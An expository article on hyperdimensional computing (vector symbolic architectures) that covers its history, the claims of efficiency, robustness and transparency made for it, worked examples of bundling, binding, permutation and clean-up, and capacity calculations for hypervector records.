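# Hyperdimensional computing as an alternative representation for transparent and robust machine learning

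## What hyperdimensional computing is and what is claimed for it

Hyperdimensional computing (HDC) is a way of computing with very long lists of numbers, called hypervectors. Each item a program deals with, whether a letter, a colour, a sensor reading or a whole scene, has its own hypervector, typically with 1,000 to 10,000 components. Most hypervectors start out random. A few arithmetic operations combine them into further hypervectors of the same length, and the program gets its answers by checking which hypervectors resemble each other. The field, also called "vector symbolic architectures", began in cognitive science with the question of how brain cells could hold structured thoughts. Engineers took it up for machine learning in the 2010s. Its advocates present it as a more efficient, robust and transparent alternative to neural networks.

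### Three ways to represent a red circle

Kanerva (2009) describes computing as the transformation of representations by rules in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, the tutorial that gave the field its present name. A representation is a pattern in some physical medium, such as the on and off settings of a row of switches. Different things must have different patterns, and the choice of pattern determines which operations are easy. For example, writing a number as a product of primes makes multiplication simple and addition awkward, while binary notation is a compromise between the two.

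The same kind of choice arises for an object with a shape and a colour. One option is to give every combination its own unit. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Computation Reimagines Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article for general readers, a neural network that tells circles from squares needs two output units, and one that must also tell red from blue needs four. Ten shapes, ten colours and ten sizes would require a thousand. Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that a brain that worked this way would need "a purple Volkswagen detector". Anyone with the list of labels can read such a code. Kanerva (1997), in *Fully Distributed Representation*, grants that these codes are easy to interpret but objects that they waste bits. They also hide similarity, since the unit for "red circle" is no closer to the unit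 for "red square" than to the one for "blue square".

Assigning one unit to each property (red, blue, circle, square) would require fewer units. This works for a single object but can be ambiguous with two, because a red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four units as a blue circle beside a red square. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and it arises in any scheme that shares units between items.

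In a neural network, each input produces a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many inputs. This sharing greatly increases capacity. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula. If each item switches on 5 of 100 units, there is room for 20 items when no two may overlap and about 75 million when they may. The drawback is that the state of one unit usually means nothing without the others.

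A representation with shared units can still be readable, though. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. People had assigned each of its output units a named phonetic feature, such as "nasal" or "front", so a person could identify a vowel from the pattern. In the inner layers of a trained network, nobody chooses the features; training produces whatever pattern reduces the network's errors. The resulting vector of activations is a learned representation, and finding out what it encodes is itself a research problem.

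A hypervector also spreads its information over all its components, but the designer chooses its ingredients beforehand. To represent the red circle, the designer draws six random vectors, for SHAPE, COLOUR, CIRCLE, SQUARE, RED and BLUE. In a space of thousands of dimensions, these vectors are almost certain to be nearly unrelated. Binding ties SHAPE to CIRCLE and COLOUR to RED, and bundling adds the two pairs into a single vector of the same length. To find the colour, the program undoes the binding with COLOUR, gets a noisy version of RED, and looks up the nearest match in its codebook, a stored list of hypervectors with known meanings. Adding a seventh concept takes only one more random vector and doesn't change the vectors' length.

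If a program added the pairs for a red circle to the pairs for a blue square, the sum would again not show which colour belonged to which shape. Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, avoids this by binding each object's whole description to another vector that marks it as one object.

The individual components of a hypervector are as meaningless as those of a learned representation. A person can read how the hypervector was built, but only with the codebook.

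### Where the idea came from

The first full version of the method was a reply to critics of neural networks. The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that such networks could not properly represent structured objects like sentences, in which the same parts mean different things in different arrangements. Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, responded with a method based on the tensor product. To bind a role such as "subject" to a word, one multiplies every component of the role's vector by every component of the word's vector and keeps all the products. With suitable vectors, the parts can be recovered exactly. But each binding makes the result much larger. Two vectors of 1,000 components give a million products, and binding the result to a third gives a billion. Gayler called implementations of the scheme "thoroughly impractical" for this reason.

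Tony Plate, a doctoral student of Geoffrey Hinton's at the University of Toronto, found a way to keep the length fixed. In *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1995) sums the same square table of products along its diagonals, an operation called circular convolution, so that two vectors of length *n* yield one vector of length *n*. A bound pair can then be bound again like any other item. Keeping the length fixed makes unbinding less accurate. It returns a distorted copy, and a separate memory of known vectors is needed to identify the original.

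Kanerva independently arrived at a similar algebra, in an especially simple form that uses only 0s and 1s. His 1997 paper compares this representation with an ordinary database record. The record for Pat Smith, male, aged 66, takes 68 bits. The first 60 spell the name, bit 61 gives the sex, and the last seven give the age, so flipping bit 61 changes only the recorded sex. In the corresponding 10,000-bit hypervector, each bit carries a little information about all three facts. Kanerva also warns, as enthusiasts do not always do, that the examples work because the records have few fields, and that the readout becomes unreliable with too many.

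Ross Gayler invented the older of the field's two names in 2003 to cover Plate's scheme, Kanerva's and several relatives. He was responding to challenges from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who asked how neurons could assemble the structure of a new sentence in the time it takes to hear one. Gayler counted roughly 130 elements and 160 relations between them in Jackendoff's example, "The little star's beside a big star". In principle, binding handles new structures well because it takes a single pass and needs no training, but Gayler conceded that nobody yet had a system that could decide from the input alone which bindings to make. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) still presents the method as a way to resolve the tension between the machinery of the brain and the structure that cognition seems to require.

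### Why engineers took it up

For a long time, few people in artificial intelligence paid attention to hyperdimensional computing. Kleyko and colleagues attribute the later interest partly to outreach and some successful applications, but mainly to a search for alternatives to the von Neumann computer, the standard design in which a processor fetches its data from a separate memory. Datta (2022), in *Generic architectures for efficient Hyper-Dimensional Computing*, traces that search to a slowdown in shrinking chip components just as machine learning was increasing the demand for computation. The problem was worst for small devices. *Fast, Efficient, and Robust Learning with Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, begins with networked sensors that cannot run large models and so send their data to the cloud, which is less secure,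 slower and uses more energy.

HDC looked well suited to parallel hardware because most of its operations treat each component separately, so a chip can process thousands of them at once. *PULP-HD* (2018), an engineering paper on a low-power processor, lists this parallelism among the method's attractions, together with robustness and "graceful degradation", meaning that errors reduce performance gradually instead of causing a sudden failure. Graceful degradation matters for unconventional hardware, which can be noisy. Rahimi, Le Gallo and Sebastian, of IBM Research Europe, put a complete HDC system on memristive crossbars, which are grids of tiny devices that store values as electrical resistance and compute where the values are stored. These devices reduce data traffic between memory and processor, but they are noisy. The IBM group nonetheless claimed "extreme robustness and energy-efficiency"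 in recognising languages, sorting news and classifying hand gestures. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) is more ambitious and proposes hypervector operations as a common layer between programs and emerging hardware.

Plate and Gayler wanted to represent sentences and nested structures, but later work applied HDC to classification. A basic HDC classifier for handwritten digits turns each training image into a hypervector, adds up the hypervectors for each digit, and assigns a new image to whichever of the ten sums it most resembles. This requires much less of the algebra than representing a sentence does. A good result in gesture recognition is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, and showing that vector arithmetic can solve an analogy does little to establish how accurate HDC will be on sensor data.

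### The three claims

The April 2023 Quanta Magazine article presents the advocates' case for hyperdimensional computing. It describes the promise as "efficient and robust" computing and machine decisions that are "entirely transparent". The article is journalism based largely on interviews with people who work on the method, so it is a useful record of what they were claiming at the time but poor evidence that the claims are true.

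The article attributes the efficiency of hyperdimensional computing largely to not having to be exact. Xun Jiao, a computer scientist at Villanova University, says that error correction can reduce an ordinary computer's performance by up to 25%. A system that tolerates errors could do without some of that protection and run on sturdy, low-power hardware. The article also calls the approach robust because a hypervector with many flipped bits is still close to the original, so reasoning with it is largely unaffected. Jiao's team reported that it tolerates hardware faults at least ten times better than neural networks do. The article's wording is strongest on transparency: "The algebra clearly tells you why the system chose the answer it did." Olshausen hopes people will understand AI systems "just like we understand an airplane or a television set".

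Abbas Rahimi of IBM demonstrated a system that combines a neural network with hypervector algebra to solve abstract visual reasoning puzzles. Kanerva spoke of "the very beginning of time for computing with vectors". Cornelia Fermüller, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was the most cautious. She had complained that neural networks use too much power and are poorly understood, and she saw "real potential" in hyperdimensional computing. But she said it still needed testing on real-world problems and at scales closer to those of modern neural networks. Rahimi also worried about scale, particularly how to search efficiently through a billion stored items.

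Each of the three words covers several different claims, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another.

A claim that hyperdimensional computing is robust needs to specify what it is robust to. Kanerva's 2009 argument concerns a hypervector that already exists. Its information is spread evenly over all the components, so when some fail, the loss depends on how many fail, not which ones. This argument applies to faulty memory cells and noisy circuits. It does not cover noise from a camera or sensor, which enters before the classifier's encoder, the rule or network that turns raw data into a hypervector. Nor does it cover attackers, who look for the small change to the input that does the most damage rather than causing random faults.

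Calling hyperdimensional computing "efficient" leaves out the comparison. The saving may be in energy, memory or time, and it may come in training or in use. Datta claims that, on sequential prediction tasks, it achieves competitive accuracy with a far smaller model and shorter training than conventional machine learning. "Conventional" could mean a large neural network, a small one, or a simple statistical classifier that already needed few resources. A specialised chip may also be responsible for savings credited to the algorithm. Hypervectors are not compact in themselves: Pat Smith's 68 bits became 10,000. In *Energy-Efficient Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing Using Voltage Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that storing and processing so much data takes significant energy. They rely on the method's tolerance of errors to reduce that energy use, so part of the efficiency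 claim depends on the robustness claim.

"Transparent" is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on who is looking and at which part. Researchers tend to use a more modest word. *Efficient Biosignal Processing Using Hyperdimensional Computing*, by Rahimi, Kanerva and colleagues, lists "analyzability". An example from Kanerva's tutorial shows what that can mean. He encodes a rule of kinship as a hypervector, and from "Anna is the mother of Bill" and "Bill is the father of Cid" it correctly yields that Anna is Cid's grandmother. The same construction fails for "a brother of my brother is my brother", where the output most resembles one of the premises instead of the conclusion. Working through the algebra shows that this happens because a term in the rule copies the premises into the answer.

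This is transparency for a designer who knows the codebook and can do the derivation. A doctor who wants to know why a device flagged one patient's signal needs a different kind, as does an auditor who wants to know what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs. In the hybrid systems that Olshausen and Rahimi were developing, a neural network first turns the image into a hypervector, and the algebra applies only after that step. Someone could follow all of the algebra and still not know why the network produced the hypervector for a circle.

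## Hypervectors and the operations on them

All the arithmetic of hyperdimensional computing depends on long random vectors almost never resembling each other, which can be derived in a few lines.

### Near-orthogonality

Take two vectors A and B with D components each, and fill every position by tossing a fair coin, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails. For vectors of this kind the cosine, the usual measure of similarity, is the average of the products of matching components:

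cos(A, B) = (1/D) · Σ AᵢBᵢ

The cosine is 1 if the vectors are identical, −1 if they differ everywhere, and 0 if they agree in exactly half the positions. For two independent random vectors, each product AᵢBᵢ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The products are independent, so their variances add, and the sum of all D products has variance D. The cosine is this sum divided by D, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√D, which is 0.01 for 10,000 components. For 100 components the standard deviation would be 0.1, and accidental resemblances would be common.

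The standard deviation describes a typical pair. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound on sums of independent random quantities, covers the rare unlucky ones:

P(|cos(A, B)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−Dε²/2)

With D = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is −50 and the bound is about 4·10⁻²². With D = 1,000 and the same ε, the bound is about 0.013.

The chance that at least one pair in a collection of random vectors reaches a given cosine is at most the number of pairs times the chance for a single pair. A billion random vectors form about 5·10¹⁷ pairs, so the chance that any pair reaches a cosine of 0.1 is no more than about 1 in 5,000. A space of 10,000 dimensions has room for only 10,000 vectors at exact right angles to each other. If the vectors need only be nearly at right angles, the number of distinct items rises from D to a number that grows exponentially with D.

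Kanerva's tutorial derives the same result for vectors of 0s and 1s, where the natural measure of similarity is the share of components that are equal. Two random vectors of 10,000 bits differ in 5,000 places on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Fewer than one in a billion possible vectors lie within 4,700 bits of a given vector. A cosine of *c* corresponds to an equal share of (1 + *c*)/2.

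Thirty bits are enough to tell a billion items apart. The other 9,970 bits in a 10,000-bit hypervector provide redundancy, which makes the approximate operations below usable.

The derivation assumes that every component is an independent toss. Vectors from a camera or a microphone don't meet that condition, as Plate conceded to critics of his method, and he proposed a separate memory to translate them into vectors that do. Near-orthogonality is also wrong for things that ought to resemble each other, such as the numbers 20 and 21, so an encoder for numerical data has to build the similarity in.

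### Bundling

Three vectors of eight components are enough to follow the operations by hand:

- A = (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1)
- B = (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1)
- C = (+1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1)

These vectors are hand-picked so that each pair has a cosine of exactly 0, but pairs of random vectors with thousands of components have a cosine close to 0 without any hand-picking.

Bundling adds vectors component by component:

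A + B + C = (3, −1, −1, 1, −1, −3, 1, 1)

The sum has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of the three. A designer who wants to return to +1 and −1 then applies the sign rule, which keeps only the sign of each component:

sgn(A + B + C) = (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1)

This vector agrees with each of A, B and C in six of its eight positions, so its cosine with each is 0.5. A bundle is therefore similar to everything in it. Bundling is a natural way to represent sets, because sets that share members also get similar vectors.

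The cosine between a plain sum of *k* unrelated vectors and each of those vectors is 1/√*k*, which limits how many a bundle can usefully hold. Under the sign rule, an even number of vectors can produce ties, which programs usually break at random or by adding one more random vector. Applying the rule after every addition instead of once at the end changes the result, because the latest vector then counts as much as all the earlier ones combined. Adding a vector to itself only doubles it, so the sign rule gives the same result for two stars as for one.

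### Binding, and what a plain sum leaves out

Binding multiplies two vectors component by component:

A × B = (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1)

The product has a cosine of about 0 with both A and B, because it agrees with A wherever B has a +1 and disagrees wherever B has a −1, and a random B has about as many of one as the other. Gayler writes that multiplication destroys similarity, whereas addition, the bundling operation, preserves it.

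Binding two vectors to the same third vector by multiplication preserves their similarity. The cosine of A × C with B × C equals the cosine of A with B, because the two Cs cancel. Kanerva compares this to moving a whole constellation to another part of the space without changing the distances between its stars. Binding also distributes over bundling, so C × (A + B) = C × A + C × B. This rule makes it possible to work out on paper what a complicated hypervector contains.

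The binding problem shows why both operations are needed. If a program only adds, a red circle with a blue square and a blue circle with a red square both become

RED + CIRCLE + BLUE + SQUARE

Kleyko and colleagues give the traditional name for this loss, the "superposition catastrophe". If the program binds before it adds, it gets

RED × CIRCLE + BLUE × SQUARE

for the first scene and

BLUE × CIRCLE + RED × SQUARE

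for the second. The two sums have no term in common and are near-orthogonal. Multiplying the first by RED gives CIRCLE + RED × BLUE × SQUARE, whose cosine with CIRCLE is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The same multiplication on the second scene gives SQUARE and a different leftover.

Binding an attribute directly to an object is not always enough. In Gayler's example, a little star and a red star become

LITTLE × STAR + RED × STAR = (LITTLE + RED) × STAR

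which is also the vector for a single star that is both little and red. Gayler keeps the two stars apart by binding each one's description to its own object marker. The marker can be a reshuffled copy of the description itself, so the program doesn't have to invent a new name for each star it meets. Two stars with identical descriptions still get identical vectors, which Gayler considers reasonable.

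### Unbinding and clean-up

To undo a binding, the program multiplies by the known part again. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1,

A × (A × B) = B

Multiplying (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, −1) by (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1) component by component gives (+1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1), which is exactly B. Unbinding therefore turns a vector with no resemblance to B into one whose cosine with B is 1.

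Things become noisy when the program unbinds from a bundle. If X, Y and Z stand for name, sex and age, and P, Q and R for their values, a record like Pat Smith's is H = X × P + Y × Q + Z × R. Asking for the name means multiplying by X:

X × H = P + X × Y × Q + X × Z × R

Only P is in the codebook. The other two terms resemble nothing in it, so they act as random noise, which engineers call crosstalk. Whether a term counts as noise therefore depends on what has been stored. If the codebook also contained an entry for X × Y × Q, that entry would match the result as well as P does.

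Clean-up replaces the noisy result V with the closest codebook entry:

clean(V) = the entry E for which cos(V, E) is largest

Suppose the codebook contains A, B and C, and a calculation returns B with its third component flipped: (+1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, +1). The cosines are 0.75 with B, 0.25 with C and −0.25 with A, so clean-up returns B, and the result's similarity to B rises from 0.75 to 1. None of the other operations can remove noise like this. But if crosstalk makes the wrong entry the closest match, the program continues with a noise-free copy of the wrong vector. Plate's design therefore has clean-up also return a strength, which is low when nothing in the memory matches well.

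Clean-up can recover a vector with many flipped bits even when the codebook holds a similar one. In Kanerva's example, two 10,000-bit vectors differ in only 2,500 places, and a random third of the first vector's bits are flipped. The damaged vector is on average 3,333 bits from its original and 4,166 from the other vector, so clean-up still identifies it correctly.

The simplest clean-up method compares the noisy vector with every stored vector, as Plate's simulations did. Kanerva prefers an associative memory, which feeds each output back in as the next input and usually settles on a stored vector in fewer than ten rounds. Either way, the memory must already contain every item the system might need to output.

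In nested structures, the designer also has to decide how often to clean up. Plate encodes "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" by using the vector for "Mark ate the fish" as the object of "cause". A program can find who ate in one step by unbinding both levels at once, or it can extract the inner sentence, clean it up, and then find the eater. The second method is slower but more accurate, and it requires a codebook entry for the whole inner sentence.

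### Permutation

Permutation reorders the components in a fixed way. The usual choice is to shift every component one place to the right and move the last one to the front. Writing ρ for this shift,

ρ(B) = (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1)

which has a cosine of 0 with B. Eight components are too few to rely on this (the cosine of ρ(A) with A is −0.5), but for random vectors with thousands of components it holds almost always. Shifting to the left restores the original exactly. Permuting two vectors in the same way leaves their similarity to each other unchanged.

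The main use of permutation is to record order. The bundle A + B is the same as B + A, but ρ(A) + B, which can mean "A, then B", differs from ρ(B) + A. Kanerva uses the sequences ABCDE and XYCDZ to show why longer histories matter. If a memory records only which letter follows which, the letter after D could be E or Z. If it stores ρρρ(B) + ρρ(C) + ρ(D) + E, someone who has just seen B, C and D can build the first three terms, retrieve the stored sum, and subtract those terms to get E.

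Permutation can also be combined with binding. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) uses the standard encoding of a three-letter sequence, in which "the" becomes T × ρ(H) × ρρ(E). This vector differs from those for "het" and "eth". Binding any vector to itself by multiplication gives a vector of all +1s, so Kanerva permutes the first member of each pair before binding. This also records which member came first.

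A permutation can take the place of a role vector, so that one permutation marks names and another marks ages. The inverse permutation then recovers the value. Multiplication can recover the role bound to a given value, but Kanerva notes that there is no practical way to compute which permutation was applied to it.

### The dollar of Mexico

The field's best-known demonstration comes from Kanerva's *What We Mean When We Say "What's the Dollar of Mexico?"* (2010). People readily understand that the answer is the peso, although Mexico has no dollar in the literal sense. The vector version begins with nine random vectors, three for roles and six for values, and combines them into two records:

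U = NAME × USA + CAPITAL × WASHINGTON + CURRENCY × DOLLAR

M = NAME × MEXICO + CAPITAL × MEXICO CITY + CURRENCY × PESO

Multiplying the records gives a mapping F = U × M. By the distributive rule, F is a sum of nine products, one for each pairing of a term from U with a term from M. In three of them the same role appears twice and cancels. For example, CURRENCY × DOLLAR × CURRENCY × PESO reduces to DOLLAR × PESO. So

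F = USA × MEXICO + WASHINGTON × MEXICO CITY + DOLLAR × PESO + six mixed products

The mixed products, such as NAME × USA × CAPITAL × MEXICO CITY, don't simplify. To ask for the dollar of Mexico, the program multiplies F by DOLLAR:

DOLLAR × F = PESO + eight other products

The result is a sum of nine vectors that are near-orthogonal to each other, so its cosine with PESO is 1/√9, or 1/3.

If the designer applies the sign rule to both records first, the final product is slightly less similar to PESO. Each record is then a majority vote among three terms and matches each term in three quarters of its components. The product matches PESO where U and M both match their currency terms (9/16 of the components) and where both differ from them, because the two errors cancel (1/16). In total, 10/16 or 62.5% of the components match, which gives a cosine of 0.25.

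An unrelated codebook entry has a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 at 10,000 components. PESO's cosine is therefore 25 standard deviations above the level expected by chance, and clean-up returns PESO practically every time. With 100 components the standard deviation would be 0.1, and clean-up would sometimes return a different entry. *Replicating "What's the Dollar of Mexico?" in HyperdimensionalComputing.jl*, a worked example for the Julia programming language, repeats the exercise with 10,000 components, each +1 or −1.

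The calculation depends on both records using the same role vectors. Suppose someone else had built Mexico's record and drawn a new random vector, MONEDA, for its currency role. The relevant product would then be CURRENCY × MONEDA × DOLLAR × PESO, and the roles wouldn't cancel. Multiplying by DOLLAR would leave CURRENCY × MONEDA × PESO, which is nearly orthogonal to PESO, so the answer couldn't be distinguished from noise. If CURRENCY and MONEDA were similar, with a cosine of 0.6, the similarity to PESO with plain sums would fall from 1/3 to 0.2, which is still easy to detect.

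The designer supplies the correspondence between the two countries before the arithmetic begins, by deciding that dollars and pesos fill the same role. The multiplication retrieves that correspondence quickly and without a search, but it doesn't discover it. A variant in Kanerva's 2009 tutorial makes this clearer. It drops the separate roles and encodes the United States as USA + DOLLAR and Mexico as USA × MEXICO + DOLLAR × PESO, so the American values serve as the roles for Mexico. *Analogical Reasoning Within a Conceptual Hyperspace* (2024) addresses part of the problem of finding correspondences with a proof of concept that includes identifying which relationships matter for an analogy, though its experiments are in toy domains.

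Kanerva also warns that mappings between records work less well, if at all, when the records agree in some of their values. Ecuador uses the US dollar, so the product of the American and Ecuadorian records contains CURRENCY × DOLLAR × CURRENCY × DOLLAR, which cancels to a vector of +1s. Multiplying by that vector changes nothing, so a query for "the Washington of Ecuador" returns QUITO from the capital terms and an equally strong WASHINGTON from the currency terms. A similar copying term spoiled Kanerva's rule about brothers. The program can exclude the word in the question from its answers, but only if its designer has foreseen the problem.

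### The main families

CURRENCY cancels with CURRENCY only if the binding operation is its own inverse, and not every version of hyperdimensional computing has such an operation. Schlegel and colleagues compare eleven implementations, which differ in the kind of numbers in their vectors and, most of all, in how they bind them.

| Family | Vector type | Binding operation | Inverse | Size after binding |
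|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor products | Real numbers | Outer product, keeping all products of components | Exact with suitable vectors | D² for two vectors, D³ for three |
| Holographic reduced representations | Real numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/D | Circular convolution | Noisy | D |
| Complex-valued holographic reduced representations | Complex numbers of length 1, stored as angles | Addition of angles | Exact, by subtracting angles | D |
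| Binary spatter codes | 0s and 1s, equally likely | XOR | Exact, by the same operation | D |
| Multiply-add-permute | +1 and −1; integers or real numbers in some versions | Componentwise multiplication | Exact for +1 and −1, by the same operation; noisy for real numbers | D |
| Sparse codes | Mostly 0s with a few 1s | Shifting of segments | Exact, by shifting back | D |

Two of the families in the table, binary spatter codes and multiply-add-permute with +1 and −1, bind in the same way. The first uses XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If 0 stands for +1 and 1 for −1, this is the same as the ordinary multiplication used by the second.

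Circular convolution sums the table of products along diagonals that wrap around the edge, so for (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1) the nine products are reduced to (5, 6, 1). A Fourier transform, which re-expresses a vector as a combination of waves, turns this operation into componentwise multiplication. The complex-valued version works with the transformed vectors directly and fixes every component at length 1, so only its angle matters. Binding adds the angles, so binding 30° to 50° gives 80°, and subtracting 50° restores 30°. If the designer allows only 0° and 180°, the components are +1 and −1 again.

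Sparse vectors can be bound in a similar way. In one method, each vector is divided into segments that contain about one 1 each. The position of the 1 in a segment of the first vector determines how far to rotate the matching segment of the second. This adds the two positions, wrapping around at the end of the segment. Another sparse method, context-dependent thinning, combines the 1s from both vectors and then removes some of them. The result still resembles the inputs, so a program has to search for the parts level by level instead of unbinding them.

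Plate's derivation shows that each component recovered by the approximate inverse of circular convolution is the original plus many leftover products, whose combined variance is about the same as that of the component itself. Unbinding even a single pair therefore returns a vector with a cosine of only about 0.71 to the original. Convolution also has an exact inverse, but Schlegel and colleagues explain that the approximate one is more stable when the input already contains noise.

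In families without a self-inverse binding, answering "What is the dollar of Mexico?" takes two steps. The program first unbinds DOLLAR from the American record to get a noisy version of CURRENCY, then unbinds that from the Mexican record to get PESO. It must keep both records in memory and perform an extra operation for every question, whereas Kanerva's method can answer any number of questions from the single vector F. *Sparse binding demo*, an online worked example, sets up the same question for sparse vectors of 2,000 components.

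Binding operations also differ in whether order matters. Convolution, XOR and multiplication give the same result whichever vector comes first. Plate notes that this can cause confusion when a sentence contains another of the same type, because the agent of the object then has the same address as the object of the agent. Two of the families that Schlegel and colleagues include avoid this ambiguity by turning one of the vectors into a matrix, but binding then takes on the order of D² steps, compared with D log D for circular convolution and D for componentwise multiplication. Researchers are still developing new architectures, as the title of *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2024) indicates.

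An exact inverse matters less in practice than it appears to in the table, because it eliminates noise only when a record holds a single pair. With several pairs, unbinding returns crosstalk in every family, so the program needs clean-up anyway. Schlegel and colleagues bundled 15 bound pairs and measured how many components each family needed to recover the parts almost perfectly. Holographic reduced representations, which have a noisy inverse, needed about 520, and binary spatter codes, which have an exact one, needed about 750. The binary vector still takes less memory, because each of its components is a single bit and a real-valued component is far larger.

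## How much one hypervector can hold

Each pair in a record adds crosstalk when a program reads out any other pair. Schlegel and colleagues stored only 15 pairs, and a short calculation shows how many a record can hold before it begins to fail.

### Crosstalk in a record of K pairs

Let H be the plain sum of K bound pairs, built from vectors whose D components are each +1 or −1. Unbinding the first role gives its value, P, plus K − 1 leftover products. Clean-up then scores each candidate in the codebook by its dot product with this noisy vector, which ranks the candidates in the same order as the cosine.

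P scores D for matching itself. Each leftover product adds noise with variance D, so the noise in P's score has variance (K − 1)D. A wrong candidate Q matches none of the K terms, and its score is pure noise with variance KD. P therefore leads Q by D on average, and the variance of that lead is about 2KD. In standard deviations, the lead is

z = D / √(2KD) = √(D / 2K)

With 10,000 components and 100 pairs, z is about 7.1. A given wrong candidate then scores higher than P less than once in a trillion readouts, so errors are negligible even with 1,000 candidate values. At 300 pairs, z is 4.1 and a given wrong candidate scores higher than P about once in 45,000 readouts. The chance that any of the 999 wrong candidates does so is therefore at most about 2%. At 1,000 pairs, z is 2.2, and on average about 13 wrong candidates score higher than P.

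The same reasoning gives the length a designer needs. The chance that a normal variable falls z standard deviations below its mean is at most ½·exp(−z²/2), and here z²/2 is D/4K. For a codebook of N candidates and an error rate of at most ε, it is therefore enough that

D ≥ 4K · ln(N / 2ε)

For 100 pairs, 1,000 candidates and a 1% error rate, this comes to about 4,300 components. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the length, but keeping 100 pairs and raising the number of candidates to a million increases it only to about 7,100.

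Adding up the chances overstates the errors, because wrong candidates tend to overtake P together, on the occasions when P's own noise is unlucky. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, give the exact expression:

P(correct) = ∫ φ(h) · Φ(h + s)^(N−1) dh, with s = √(D/K)

Here *h* is the noise in the right value's score, φ is the bell curve, and Φ(h + s) is the chance that one wrong candidate stays below that score. For the right value to come first, all N − 1 wrong candidates must stay below it. At 300 pairs the formula gives an error rate of 0.9% instead of 2%. At 1,000 pairs the right value comes first 47% of the time, although on average 13 wrong candidates beat it.

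The formula assumes that all components of all codebook vectors are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution. It also assumes that the operation marking each position preserves the components' variance and can be applied many times before its results repeat, and that D and K are large. Frady and colleagues found that the formula matched simulations of +1 and −1 vectors with permutation, of both kinds of holographic reduced representation, and of binding by random matrices. Making the codebook sparse made no difference until some vectors contained only zeros.

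They also measured capacity in bits. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, a program can recover at most nearly 0.4 bits per component, about four times what earlier analyses had suggested. But at that maximum, many individual answers are wrong. When readout is nearly error-free, the capacity is about 0.27 bits per component. Each component of a plain sum is a whole number that takes several bits to store, so a hypervector uses storage less efficiently than an ordinary file.

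### Unlucky sets

These calculations assume that the contents of a record were chosen independently of the codebook. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, show how much this assumption matters. They count an item as present in a bundle if its score exceeds half that of a perfect match. For any one set fixed in advance, D needs to grow only in proportion to the set's size times the logarithm of the codebook's size. To guarantee that one codebook decodes every possible set of that size, their proof requires D to grow with the square of the set's size.

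For sets of 100 out of 1,000 items and a 1% chance of failure, their inequalities require about 9,800 components in the first case and 1.5 million in the second. These lengths are sufficient, but shorter vectors may also work. Still, it is easy to construct a set that makes a 10,000-component codebook fail, by choosing any item to leave out and bundling the 100 other codebook entries most similar to it. Each entry has a cosine of only about 0.018 with the absent item, but together they give it a score about 1.75 times that of a perfect match. Random data will practically never produce such a set, but someone with access to the codebook could.

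### What the sign rule costs

So far the record has been a plain sum. If the designer applies the sign rule, each component keeps only the majority sign, and the record's cosine with each of its K terms falls from 1/√K to about 0.8/√K, where the exact factor is √(2/π). This reduces z by about a fifth, and restoring it takes π/2, or about 1.57, times as many components.

The cost depends on how close the record is to its limit. These are the error rates for 10,000 components and 1,000 candidates:

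| Pairs | z, plain sum | Wrong answers, plain sum | Wrong answers, sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | Under 1 in a billion | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| 300 | 4.1 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 53% | 75% |

This probably explains most of the gap that Schlegel and colleagues measured between binary spatter codes, which use the sign rule, and holographic reduced representations, which don't. The binary spatter codes needed 1.44 times as many components. A designer can also clip the sum, which is a middle option between a plain sum and the sign rule. Thomas and colleagues note that clipping a sum of K vectors to a range of a few times √K loses almost nothing.

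In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) prove that the law has the same form under the sign rule. The length needed to test whether an item is in a bundle is proportional to the number of items times the logarithm of the number of possible items. The same holds for records, provided roles and values come from separate lists and each role occurs only once. Their theorems don't specify the constants, so they give the growth rate of the length but not its actual value. For plain sums, the theorems also cover bundles of products with more than two factors, where the length in the bound rises very steeply with the number of factors.

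### Nested structures and endless streams

Suppose records are nested three levels deep, with ten values in each record. As a plain sum, this structure is a bundle of 1,000 products. If a program unbinds all three levels at once, the result includes crosstalk from all 1,000, so z is 2.2, the same as for a flat record of 1,000 values.

If the program applies the sign rule at every level, the cosines multiply. A majority vote over ten vectors has a cosine of about 0.25 with each of them. After three levels, the cosine with the value sought is 0.25 cubed, or about 0.015, which is close to the values of around 0.01 that chance alone produces. If the program cleans up after each level, every readout starts from a noise-free vector and has a cosine of 0.25, which is 25 standard deviations above chance.

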